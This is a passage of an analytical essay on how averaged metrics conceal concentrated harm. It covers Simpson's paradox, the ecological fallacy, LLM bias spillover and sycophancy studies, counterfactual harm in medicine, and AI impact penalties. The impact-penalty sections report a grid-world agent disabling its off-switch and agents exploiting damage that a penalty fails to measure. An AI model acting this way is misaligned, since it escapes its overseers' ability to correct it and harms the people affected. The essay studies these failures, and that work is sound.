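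Which figures to believe about the AI update therefore depends on why B's use fell. If a rival product happened to attract B's users that month, the update did harm, and the fair comparison is 5.5% with 6.6%, or 1,100 extra harmful uses per 100,000. If the update drove B's users away, it did prevent harmful uses, and the fall of 3,220 is part of its effect. But people who leave because a system has got worse for them lose whatever good it did them. A rate per use can't capture that loss, though tracking the same people before and after the update could.

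Groups based on scores or grades can mislead in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how American students' average score on a verbal admissions test rose between 1992 and 2002, even though it fell in every grade group from A+ to C. Schools had started giving higher grades, so the best students in each group moved up to the next one. If a company changed how it assigned risk scores to its customers, average harm within each risk band could rise or fall without anyone being better or worse off.

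A grouping variable can also be a product of discrimination. Suppose an employer hires half of all qualified applicants and a tenth of the unqualified ones, whatever their race. Because of discrimination at school, 40% of Black applicants are qualified, compared with 80% of white applicants:

| Hiring rate | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50% | 50% |
| Unqualified | 10% | 10% |
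| All | 26% | 42% |

Comparing equally qualified applicants shows no gap, which is the right result for judging whether this employer discriminates. But the 16-point gap is the right figure for measuring how much discrimination has harmed Black applicants, and a metric that adjusted for qualifications would show no harm.

Choice of department at Berkeley is also a step between gender and admission, not a common cause of both, because gender presumably influenced where people applied. Comparing men and women within departments is a reasonable way to judge the admissions committees, but it explains little about why women applied where places were scarce. It would also have hidden any decision by the university to keep places scarce in certain departments because women favoured them.

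Grouping can even create a correlation between unrelated things. In Pearl's example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one landed tails, if the first landed heads, we can infer that the second landed tails. The same can happen with complaints about an AI system. Suppose people complain if they have suffered badly or know the procedure well, and these two things are unrelated. Among those who complain, people who know the procedure will have suffered less on average, since the others complained only because they had suffered badly. An auditor who looked only at complaints might wrongly conclude that the system harms people less if they know the procedure.

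### From groups to individuals

Sometimes an auditor has only averages for areas or groups. Drawing conclusions about individuals from these averages is known as the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, although most people credit the sociologist William Robinson, who published the standard demonstration in 1950.

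Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to calculate how illiteracy was correlated with foreign birth and with being Black. (A negative correlation means that one tends to be lower where the other is higher.) The answer depended on the unit:

| Unit | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.118 | 0.203 |
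| 48 states | −0.526 | 0.773 |
| Nine regions | −0.619 | 0.946 |

About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, because immigrants tended to live where illiteracy was low anyway. Merging the states into nine regions made this negative correlation stronger, although nothing about any individual had changed.

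State percentages can't settle the question because they don't show which people have both characteristics. If 10% of a state's people are foreign-born and 10% are illiterate, these could be the same people or entirely different ones. Robinson's equation, rearranged, shows what is missing:

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation across areas and $r_w$ is the average correlation within areas. The terms $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. Unless the clustering is complete, knowing $r_e$ alone isn't enough to work out $r$.

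A regulator who had only the average harm in each district could also miss damage to a group G. Districts with many members of G might have lower average harm than other districts, even if members of G suffered more than their neighbours in every district. The regulator would need individual records to see whether they did.

But individual records alone may not be enough. In a reanalysis of Robinson's data reported by Harvard Medical School, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues argue that individual correlations can't fully explain what happens to people, because their context also affects them. They want researchers to study both individuals and their context. For a harm metric, this means recording where people live or which version of a system they use, as well as who they are.

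### Small groups and chance

There is a mathematical argument for using finer groupings to choose among applicants. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider scoring rules that group distinguishable applicants together and give each the group's average score. They prove that for any such rule, some more complex rule can admit both better-qualified people and more people from a disadvantaged group. For example, a college that ignores essays takes away a disadvantaged student's chance to stand out by writing a good one.

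The proof treats each applicant's true merit as known, whereas an auditor has to estimate harm rates from limited data. In Berkeley's department B, only 25 women applied and 17 got in. If the department had turned down two more women, their admission rate would have been 60%, below the men's 63%. Only department A has a gap that chance would rarely produce, so women's higher admission rates in four of the six departments are weaker evidence than they seem.

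The update example shows how quickly finer groups become uninformative. After the update, B uses the system 10,000 times, which is enough to measure a rate of 12% quite precisely. If the developer divides these uses into 100 subgroups of 100, and the true rate is 12% in all of them, most of the measured rates will fall between 6% and 18%. The update's 2-point increase would be too small to distinguish from this noise, and many subgroups would seem to have improved.

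Buyl and De Bie warn that checking every combination of attributes loses the statistical power that makes group comparisons attractive. But an auditor who checks only broad groups may miss fairness gerrymandering. Statisticians often compromise by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average, with larger adjustments for smaller groups. This reduces false alarms, but if a small group suffers far more harm than others, the adjustment understates that harm.

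### Bias spillover in language models

Pooled results can also hide damage when the mix of cases hardly changes. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) studied bias spillover, where training a model to be fairer in one respect makes it less fair in another. They trained three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to give unbiased answers to questions about gender. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair.

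The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. Paraschou and colleagues used 3,847 gender questions for training and kept 961 for testing. Before and after training, they also tested each model on questions about other attributes, including age, race, religion, disability and physical appearance. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, and the other half give enough information to answer. One ambiguous question describes a male and a female preschool teacher without saying how well either teaches, and asks which is the bad one. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

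When the researchers pooled both kinds of question, accuracy improved for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. There was no sign of spillover. Separating the two kinds gave a different picture for physical appearance:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Pooled |
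|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

All three losses were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On ambiguous questions, Llama also lost 5.63 points for sexual orientation and 3.98 for disability.

Paraschou and colleagues connect their results to Simpson's paradox, but the results don't show the kind of reversal in the update example. The benchmark contains equal numbers of two kinds of question, and accuracy fell on one kind and rose on the other. Llama's pooled gain is close to the plain average of its loss and its gain, which partly cancel out, as they can within any group. So keeping the weight of each kind of question the same before and after training, which prevents a Simpson reversal, wouldn't have revealed the loss.

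The size of Mistral's loss is less certain. Before training, Mistral failed to give a valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions on physical appearance, and the published percentages seem to leave these out. Counting them as wrong would reduce its loss on ambiguous questions from 11 points to about 8. Some of the study's other statistics contain errors, including a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible because p-values can't exceed 1. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

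Whether training made the models better or worse on physical appearance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Answering "unknown" when the text contains the answer is unhelpful, while picking someone out without evidence may repeat a stereotype, although accuracy scores don't show whether it does. Training made Llama worse if a mistake on an ambiguous question is more than about 1.4 times as bad as one on a question with enough information. For Qwen, the threshold is about 3.6 times.

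## Whether an average effect near zero means nobody was harmed

In the bias spillover study, gains on one kind of question hid losses on another until the researchers separated the two. When gains for some people cancel out losses for others, it may be impossible to separate them. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a company that tests a new version of its website. Half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over everyone who used to ignore the site and put off everyone who used to click. The average effect is zero either way, but in the second case half of all users are worse off.

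### Bounds on the share harmed

Let $q$ be the success rate before a change and $p$ the rate after it. Some people succeed either way and some fail either way. A share $B$ benefits, succeeding only with the change, and a share $H$ suffers harm, succeeding only without it. People who succeed either way add equally to both rates, so

$$p - q = B - H.$$

Since $B$ can't be negative, $H$ is at least $q - p$. Everyone in $H$ succeeds before the change and fails after it, so $H$ can't exceed $q$ or $1 - p$. Together:

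$$\max(0,\ q - p)\ \le\ H\ \le\ \min(q,\ 1 - p).$$

When both rates are 50%, $H$ can be anything from 0% to 50%, and it is 25% if each person's two outcomes are independent. When both rates are 99%, $H$ is at most 1%.

A larger trial doesn't narrow this range. A perfect randomised trial measures $p$ and $q$ exactly, but each person gets only one version, so the data don't show what that person would have done with the other. Kallus proves that trial data determine $H$ only when, within each group of people with the same recorded traits, at least one version leads to the same outcome for everyone.

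This is a problem for any harm metric that starts from a list of individual losses, because that list can't be obtained from a trial. The average effect on the worst-affected 5% is also unknown. In the website example, everyone in that 5% loses if $H$ is 5% or more, and no one does if $H$ is zero.

Recorded traits, which statisticians call covariates, can help because the same bounds apply within each group of similar people. Suppose half of the users are long-standing and half are new. In every row of this table, the overall success rate is 50% before and after:

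| Long-standing users | New users | Share of all users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Not recorded | 0% to 50% |
| 80% before, 20% after | 20% before, 80% after | 30% to 50% |
| 80% before, 80% after | 20% before, 20% after | 0% to 20% |

In the second row, at least 60% of long-standing users (30% of all users) must have been made worse off. In the third row, at most 20% of either group can have been made worse off.

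The lower bound comes entirely from groups that do worse on average, so it measures the harm that comparing groups can reveal. Any further harm falls on people who look the same in the data as others who gained or were unaffected.

Kallus applies the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. Replacing private with public counselling would slightly raise the share of people who found work within six months. The lower bound on the share harmed is zero without covariates but above zero with them, even allowing for sampling error. The switch must therefore stop some people from finding work within that period, though the bounds can't identify them.

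### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Knowing how a treatment works can narrow the range further. In the example from *Counterfactual harm*, 50% of untreated patients survive, compared with 80% of those who take either of two drugs. Based on survival rates alone, each drug could therefore harm between 0% and 20% of patients compared with no treatment.

Richens and colleagues get their harm figures of 0% and 10% from how each drug works. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so it harms nobody. The second kills 20% of patients. If it is as likely to kill patients who would have survived untreated as those who would have died, half of those it kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients.

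Beckers and colleagues reach 16% and 20% partly because they also compare the drugs with each other. With the first drug, 20% of patients die. If the drugs' effects are independent, the second drug would have saved 80% of them, or 16% of all patients.

By the same comparison, though, the second drug also harms 16%, since the first would have saved 80% of the people the second kills. Whenever two treatments have the same success rate, $B$ equals $H$, so each harms the same number of people relative to the other.

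A broader definition of causation breaks the tie. The remaining 4% of patients would have died whatever the doctor did, but the second drug killed them before the disease could. Beckers and colleagues count the drug as the cause of those deaths.

| Rule | No treatment | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have survived untreated (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Would have survived under some alternative | 46% | 16% | 16% |
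| The same, plus deaths where the drug pre-empts the disease (Beckers and colleagues) | 46% | 16% | 20% |

The number of patients harmed also depends on the default. Treating nobody harms no one if the default is no treatment, but it harms 46% of patients under the rule that Beckers and colleagues use, where the default is being cured. This is because half of the patients die without treatment, and at least one of the drugs would have saved 92% of those.

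The 16% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that deaths with one drug are independent of deaths with the other. If the patients who die with the first drug are exactly those whom the second would kill, the first drug harms nobody under either rule. If the two sets of patients don't overlap, it harms 20% under the rule that Beckers and colleagues use.

Richens and colleagues want decision-makers to give harm extra weight. They prove that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To avoid this, Richens and colleagues subtract a further $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility. If survival is worth 1, the first drug scores 0.8 and the second scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$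 favours the first.

### The dispute in precision medicine

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm when they choose treatments for individual patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided".

Both sides discuss a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. The bounds put the share harmed between 0% and 21%. Mueller and Pearl narrow them by adding records of patients who chose for themselves. In their example, the trial results are the same for men and women, but the records differ:

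| Share of all patients of that sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment and recovered | 49% | 19% |
| Chose treatment and did not recover | 21% | 51% |
| Refused treatment and recovered | 21% | 21% |
| Refused treatment and did not recover | 9% | 9% |

Men who chose treatment and recovered make up 49% of all men. When the trial assigned treatment, 49% of treated men recovered, so men who would choose treatment account for all of those recoveries, and men who would refuse it never recover if they get it. Similarly, men who refused treatment and recovered make up 21% of all men, which matches the trial's recovery rate without treatment, so men who would choose treatment never recover without it. Treating every man therefore benefits 49% and harms 21%. The same reasoning shows that treating every woman benefits 28% and harms none, although the two situations look the same in a trial.

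Mueller and Pearl take "first, do no harm" to mean that harm should count for more than benefit. Dawid and Senn illustrate this with a doctor who treats only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. For men the ratio is 49 to 21, or about 2.3, so the doctor treats none of them and recoveries fall from 49% to 21%. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue more generally that when the outcome is death, more people will usually die under the policy that the counterfactual approach recommends.

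This objection is strong because the measured harm depends on which option is the default. If a doctor scores each option against the other, treating every man harms 21% and treating none harms 49%. The difference equals the 28-point gap in recovery rates, so the less harmful option is always the one with more recoveries. The approaches lead to different choices only if inaction is the default, which makes deaths from treatment count for more than deaths from withholding it.

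Knowing that treatment harms 21% of men is still valuable, because it suggests looking for a way to identify them. Here a doctor could ask each man whether he wants treatment. If the men who want it get it and the others don't, 70% recover. Dawid and Senn would also welcome knowing the patient's preference, as an ordinary fact about him. Replying to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that people who accept counterfactual reasoning and people who reject it will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

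The exact figures are hard to get in practice because the calculation assumes that trial participants and people who chose their own treatment are alike, including in which treatment they would choose. Dawid and Senn consider this assumption highly questionable. They cite an arthritis trial whose two sub-studies had nearly identical designs but enrolled noticeably different patients. They also doubt there is any fact about how a patient would have fared under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic.

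Some critics add that preferences about unobserved outcomes are incoherent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine Russian roulette in which the player chooses between two guns, one with a 1-in-6 chance of death and the other with a 1-in-7 chance. Under a rule that gives only half credit for a life saved by choosing the safer gun, the player should choose the more dangerous one, which is absurd.

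Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the same numbers to a judge who can release arrestees or impose cash bail. Bail lowers the share rearrested from 17% to 14%. If each person's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%, and a judge might reasonably care more about those it harms. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they are defined over both what happened and what would have happened under the other options.

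The proof rebuts the charge of incoherence, but a coherent rule can still lead to more deaths. The proof also doesn't make harm measurable. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result that data can determine the expected score only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. An extra penalty for harm doesn't have this form, because harm depends on both outcomes together, a good one under one option and a bad one under the other.

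### A harm rate in an agent's objective

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include individual harm in what an agent tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring the best total outcome over time. Li and colleagues score an action $a$, taken at time $t$ when a person is in state $x$, as

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(x;\, a,\, a').$$

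Here $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome and $a'$ is a reference action, such as medication. The harm rate $HR$ is the share of people in that state who would do worse with $a$ than with $a'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In their example, each of four patients receives either surgery or medication at two steps. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30, but at each step half of the patients do worse than they would have with medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the outcome by 0.25 units per patient and that step's harm rate from 1/2 to 0, so the second plan scores higher when $\beta$ exceeds 0.5.

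The method requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, and that the recorded state include everything that influences both the choice of action and what follows. These are common assumptions in the field. The third is harder to accept, because it fills in the information that no trial can provide. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

$$HR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'},$$

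where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations under each action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation $\rho$ between a person's outcomes under the two actions has to be assumed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data can't reveal it, and recommend trying a plausible range.

The range matters a great deal. Suppose $a$ is better by 0.5 on average, and both standard deviations are 1:

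| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

If the average effect is zero, the formula gives a harm rate of 50% for every correlation below 1. Even if two treatments were almost identical for everyone, the formula would count half of the patients as harmed, because it counts every loss, however small. A per-person threshold has the opposite fault, because it leaves out every loss below the threshold. Li and colleagues also define a "harm value" that takes the size of each loss into account, but they focus on the rate.

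Their algorithm estimates the harm rate, subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome, and then trains on the adjusted data with a standard method. They prove limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and report that in simulations it reduces harm while keeping outcomes relatively high. They also apply it to data on HIV treatment. The researchers can check who was harmed in a simulation because they generate both outcomes for each person. They can't check this for real patients, so any estimate of the harm avoided depends on the assumed correlation.

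The penalty also treats the reference action as harmless. An agent that gives medication to someone whom surgery would have helped misses the better outcome but receives no penalty.

### Opposite changes in language models

A tester can observe both outcomes for a language model by running it on two versions of the same question. The differences between the outcomes can still cancel out when the tester averages them across many questions.

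In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups and measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In one test, they told each model that its answer didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. When they adapted Qwen2.5-7B by describing the group in its prompt, this challenge raised its average accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, but 8.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong. To produce that net gain, 14.2% (8.3 + 5.9) must have changed from wrong to right.

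In another test, users suggested the right answer, doubted it or suggested a wrong one. Net sycophancy is the average change in accuracy across all three conditions. Harmful sycophancy is the average accuracy lost in the last two, where following the user leads the model astray. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of adapting the model Qwen2.5-3B, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on the group's preferred answers). The first row of this table follows from the other two:

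| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests the right answer | +22.35 | +24.85 |
| User is misleading (average of two conditions) | −4.41 | −7.61 |
| Net (average of all three) | +4.51 | +3.21 |

The fine-tuned model follows both helpful and misleading users more. Its net score is lower, at 3.21 compared with 4.51, because the extra accuracy it loses to misleading users outweighs the extra it gains from helpful ones. An auditor who looked only at the net score would prefer fine-tuning because 3.21 is closer to zero.

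Zhao and colleagues found similar cancellation across their seven measures of sycophancy. When they averaged the changes into one number per model, increases and decreases offset each other, which hid between 50% and 70% of the change.

Aggregate measures can also miss small changes that do not cancel out. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual prompting, in which a tester changes one detail of a prompt and looks for a change in the output. They made patients' messages more colourful, with exclamations and words like "really", and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient should visit a clinic. Measures that compared the model's answer probabilities case by case detected an effect, but three aggregate measures, including the share of answers that changed, did not.

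The aggregate measures lose information because they first turn each probability into a yes or no. Yang and colleagues explain that averaging isn't the cause, since they average the case-by-case measures too. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". The cut-off works like a per-person threshold, so a small shift in every case can go undetected, as happens with policy P.

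They found such a shift when they asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Because the model was usually very confident, swapping genders changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the text did.

The comparison with rewording matters because an answer can change for reasons other than the detail the tester altered. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

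## Where AI impact penalties do their adding up

A metric used only to describe a policy misses some damage by accident. If a developer builds the same metric into an AI agent's reward, the agent will tend to find the damage the metric misses, because causing that damage doesn't reduce its reward.

Most impact penalties have the same form:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta\, d(s, s').$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of what the weight has to achieve. The penalty should outweigh the little time a robot saves by walking into a vase, but the reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs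 the robot has to break.

A suitable weight for the penalty may be hard to find. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned that a designer who starts with a very large weight and slowly lowers it could go in a single step from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one. Relying too heavily on the penalty is still a practical problem. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when a penalty was the only training signal, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run.

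The weight can only scale what $d$ already records. To produce a single number, $d$ has to combine many changes, and designers have done this in very different ways.

### The largest change in any cell

Armstrong and Levinstein's main design describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each possible combination of values is a cell. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

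$$R = \max_c \left| P(c \mid \text{AI on}) - P(c \mid \text{AI off}) \right|.$$

They hoped that even a very powerful AI couldn't take control of the world without disturbing some of these facts.

Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with even odds if the AI is off. That makes about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. Now suppose the AI raises the chance of "yes" to 60% for every variable. The cell that changes most is the one where all 30 come out "yes":

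$$0.6^{30} - 0.5^{30} \approx 0.00000022.$$

The penalty is about 2 in 10 million. If the AI instead forced the world into a single cell, the penalty would be almost 1.

Yet the overall distribution has moved. The expected number of "yes" outcomes rises from 15 to 18, and someone who saw only the 30 outcomes could tell about 71% of the time whether the AI was on, compared with 50% by guessing. A designer could instead use total variation distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the cells and halves the result. This gives a score of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost two million times the score from taking the maximum.

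Adding variables makes this worse, because it divides the same probability among more cells. If an AI pushed each of 1,000 independent variables from 50% to 99%, no cell's probability would change by more than about 0.00004, even though the AI would control nearly everything. Real variables are often correlated, so the effect would be less extreme. But a design that depends on having billions of variables should not become weaker as their number grows.

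Armstrong and Levinstein said that softer versions of the maximum might work too, and some of their other proposals handle thinly spread change better. One measures how large a random sample of future facts an observer would need to detect that the AI had been on. The observer compares how probable the sample is with and without the AI, and stops when the expected ratio exceeds 10. Weak evidence from many variables therefore adds up. In the 60% example, each fact multiplies the expected ratio by 1.04, so 59 facts would be enough.

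Another proposal scores a policy by the largest change it causes in the expected value of any utility function in a large set. If the set contains one function per person, policy P scores 0.1, because that is the most anyone loses. If the set also contains a function for the total welfare of group G, in the same units, P scores 1,000, because that function adds up the members' losses before the formula takes the maximum.

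### What the agent can still do

Later designs replaced lists of facts with the agent's own abilities. In relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed at DeepMind, the reachability $R(x; y)$ is close to 1 if the agent can get quickly from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big).$$

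The formula sets gains to zero before averaging, so easier access to one state can't make up for losing access to another. An earlier type of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues objected that it gave the same score for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability fixes this only in part. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend, and the room's possible states differ only in which vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts half of those states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 for two vases and 0.999 for ten. Breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001, because the formula averages over states of the room rather than over vases.

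Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which averages over goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could still earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Doing nothing is written $\varnothing$. The penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

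If there were one equally valuable goal for each of the 100 vases, such as keeping it intact, breaking ten vases would score 0.1 and breaking all of them would score 1. But losing one goal completely would score the same as losing 1% of each. Like any average, AUP doesn't distinguish concentrated losses from thinly spread ones.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. When Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, a version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch, while the full version left the switch alone and passed all four of their other tests. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for good behaviour.

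Neither design measures people's welfare. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical because they track what the agent itself can achieve. Suppose an agent carries out policy P by taking \$10 from each member of G. If it keeps the \$100,000, AUP may penalise it for gaining power. If the money goes to a company the agent can't influence, both penalties may be close to zero.

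Turner and colleagues would reply that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, so its designers can correct it later. That is a good reason to use AUP against irreversible mistakes. But AUP does little for people who suffer before the correction, because an agent can harm them now without losing its ability to compensate them next year.

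Adding up physical changes in the world doesn't solve the problem either, because a total helps only if its units measure harm. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste. The controller would therefore release one tonne of poison rather than two tonnes of oxygen.

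### Agents that consider other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, based the agent's reward on how well others could do after it had finished its task. They represent each possible future by a value function $V$, which gives the total future reward someone can expect from a given state, and they assign it a probability $P(V)$. When the agent reaches a final state $s'$, its reward is

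$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s'),$$

where $r_1$ is its own task reward, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. The term $F$ does the aggregating. For three of the four rewards below, it takes the place shown in this formula. For the worst-off agent, a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each agent replaces $\alpha_2$.

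| Reward | Term for other people | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | Averages over all value functions |
| Worst-case | $\min_V V(s')$ | Takes the lowest value that has any chance of being right |
| Loss-only | $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ | Ignores any improvement on the starting state $s_0$, then averages |
| Worst-off agent | $\min_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_j^{(i)}(s')$ | Averages over the possibilities for each agent, then takes the lowest |

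One example compares the first three rewards. Several agents want to play with a doll, and each leaves it somewhere for the next. They enter from different places and lose a point for every step. With the expected reward, the acting agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the loss-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others and gains for the rest count as zero.

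The worst-case and worst-off rewards have similar names but average at different points. Suppose one person is certain to get 50 points, while another has a 99% chance of 100 points and a 1% chance of none. The worst-off reward averages each person's possible scores first, giving 50 and 99, and so protects the first person. The worst-case reward uses the lowest score in any single possibility, so it protects the second person, who could get zero.

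The expected reward can hide concentrated harm. If it gives 1,000 people equal weight and one of them loses 100, the average falls by 0.1, just as it would if everyone lost 0.1. In the doll example, $\alpha_2$ is 10, so, ignoring the discount, one person's loss of 100 would lower the agent's reward by only one point. The agent would accept that loss to save itself two steps.

A rule that looks only at the worst-off person can hide large losses to everyone else. Suppose one person expects 10 points and the other 999 expect 50 each. The agent could take 40 points from each of the 999, a total of 39,960, without lowering the minimum. Because the rule compares levels of welfare rather than losses, even a severe loss doesn't count unless it leaves someone below the previous minimum.

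With the loss-only reward, gains to some people can't cancel losses to others if each person has a separate value function. But Alamdari and colleagues also allow one value function to combine several people. If a single function covers all 1,000, the agent could take 99.9 points from one person and give 0.1 to each of the others without penalty, because the formula would add the gains and losses together before truncating the total.

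Their Craft World experiment used a plain weighted sum of the two agents' rewards. Each agent has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box, and leave. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and the acting agent learns what to do given the weight it places on the second agent's reward:

| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
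|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low weight, the acting agent leaves with the key and the other can never finish. If the acting agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the other 90, so returning it is worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a weight of 1, the acting agent lets the other use the key first, which gives the other 8 of its own points without changing the total.

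This result is encouraging because a tiny amount of concern prevents a large loss, but it depends on adding effects across people rather than averaging them. If the second agent were one of 1,000 people weighted equally in an average, and nobody else needed the key, the acting agent would return it only if the weight on the average exceeded 1,000/90, or about 11.

Weights can also protect particular people at others' expense. In another example, an agent's shortest route crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, preventing a third agent's trespass counts for 200 points instead of 20, so the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

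In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues later proposed giving whole subgroups their own weights. They also suggested a generalised Gini rule, which gives more weight to those with lower expected rewards. Unlike the worst-off rule, it gives every loss some weight, as long as all the weights are positive. They also suggested combining the value functions within each subgroup by voting, though a vote that followed the majority could miss a severe loss to a few members.

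Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of the approach. The agent needs realistic value functions for other people, and they don't say how to obtain them. Different people's rewards may be on different scales. The agent also receives the extra term only when it finishes, so if it has harmed others, it may have a reason never to finish.

### How an optimising agent spreads harm

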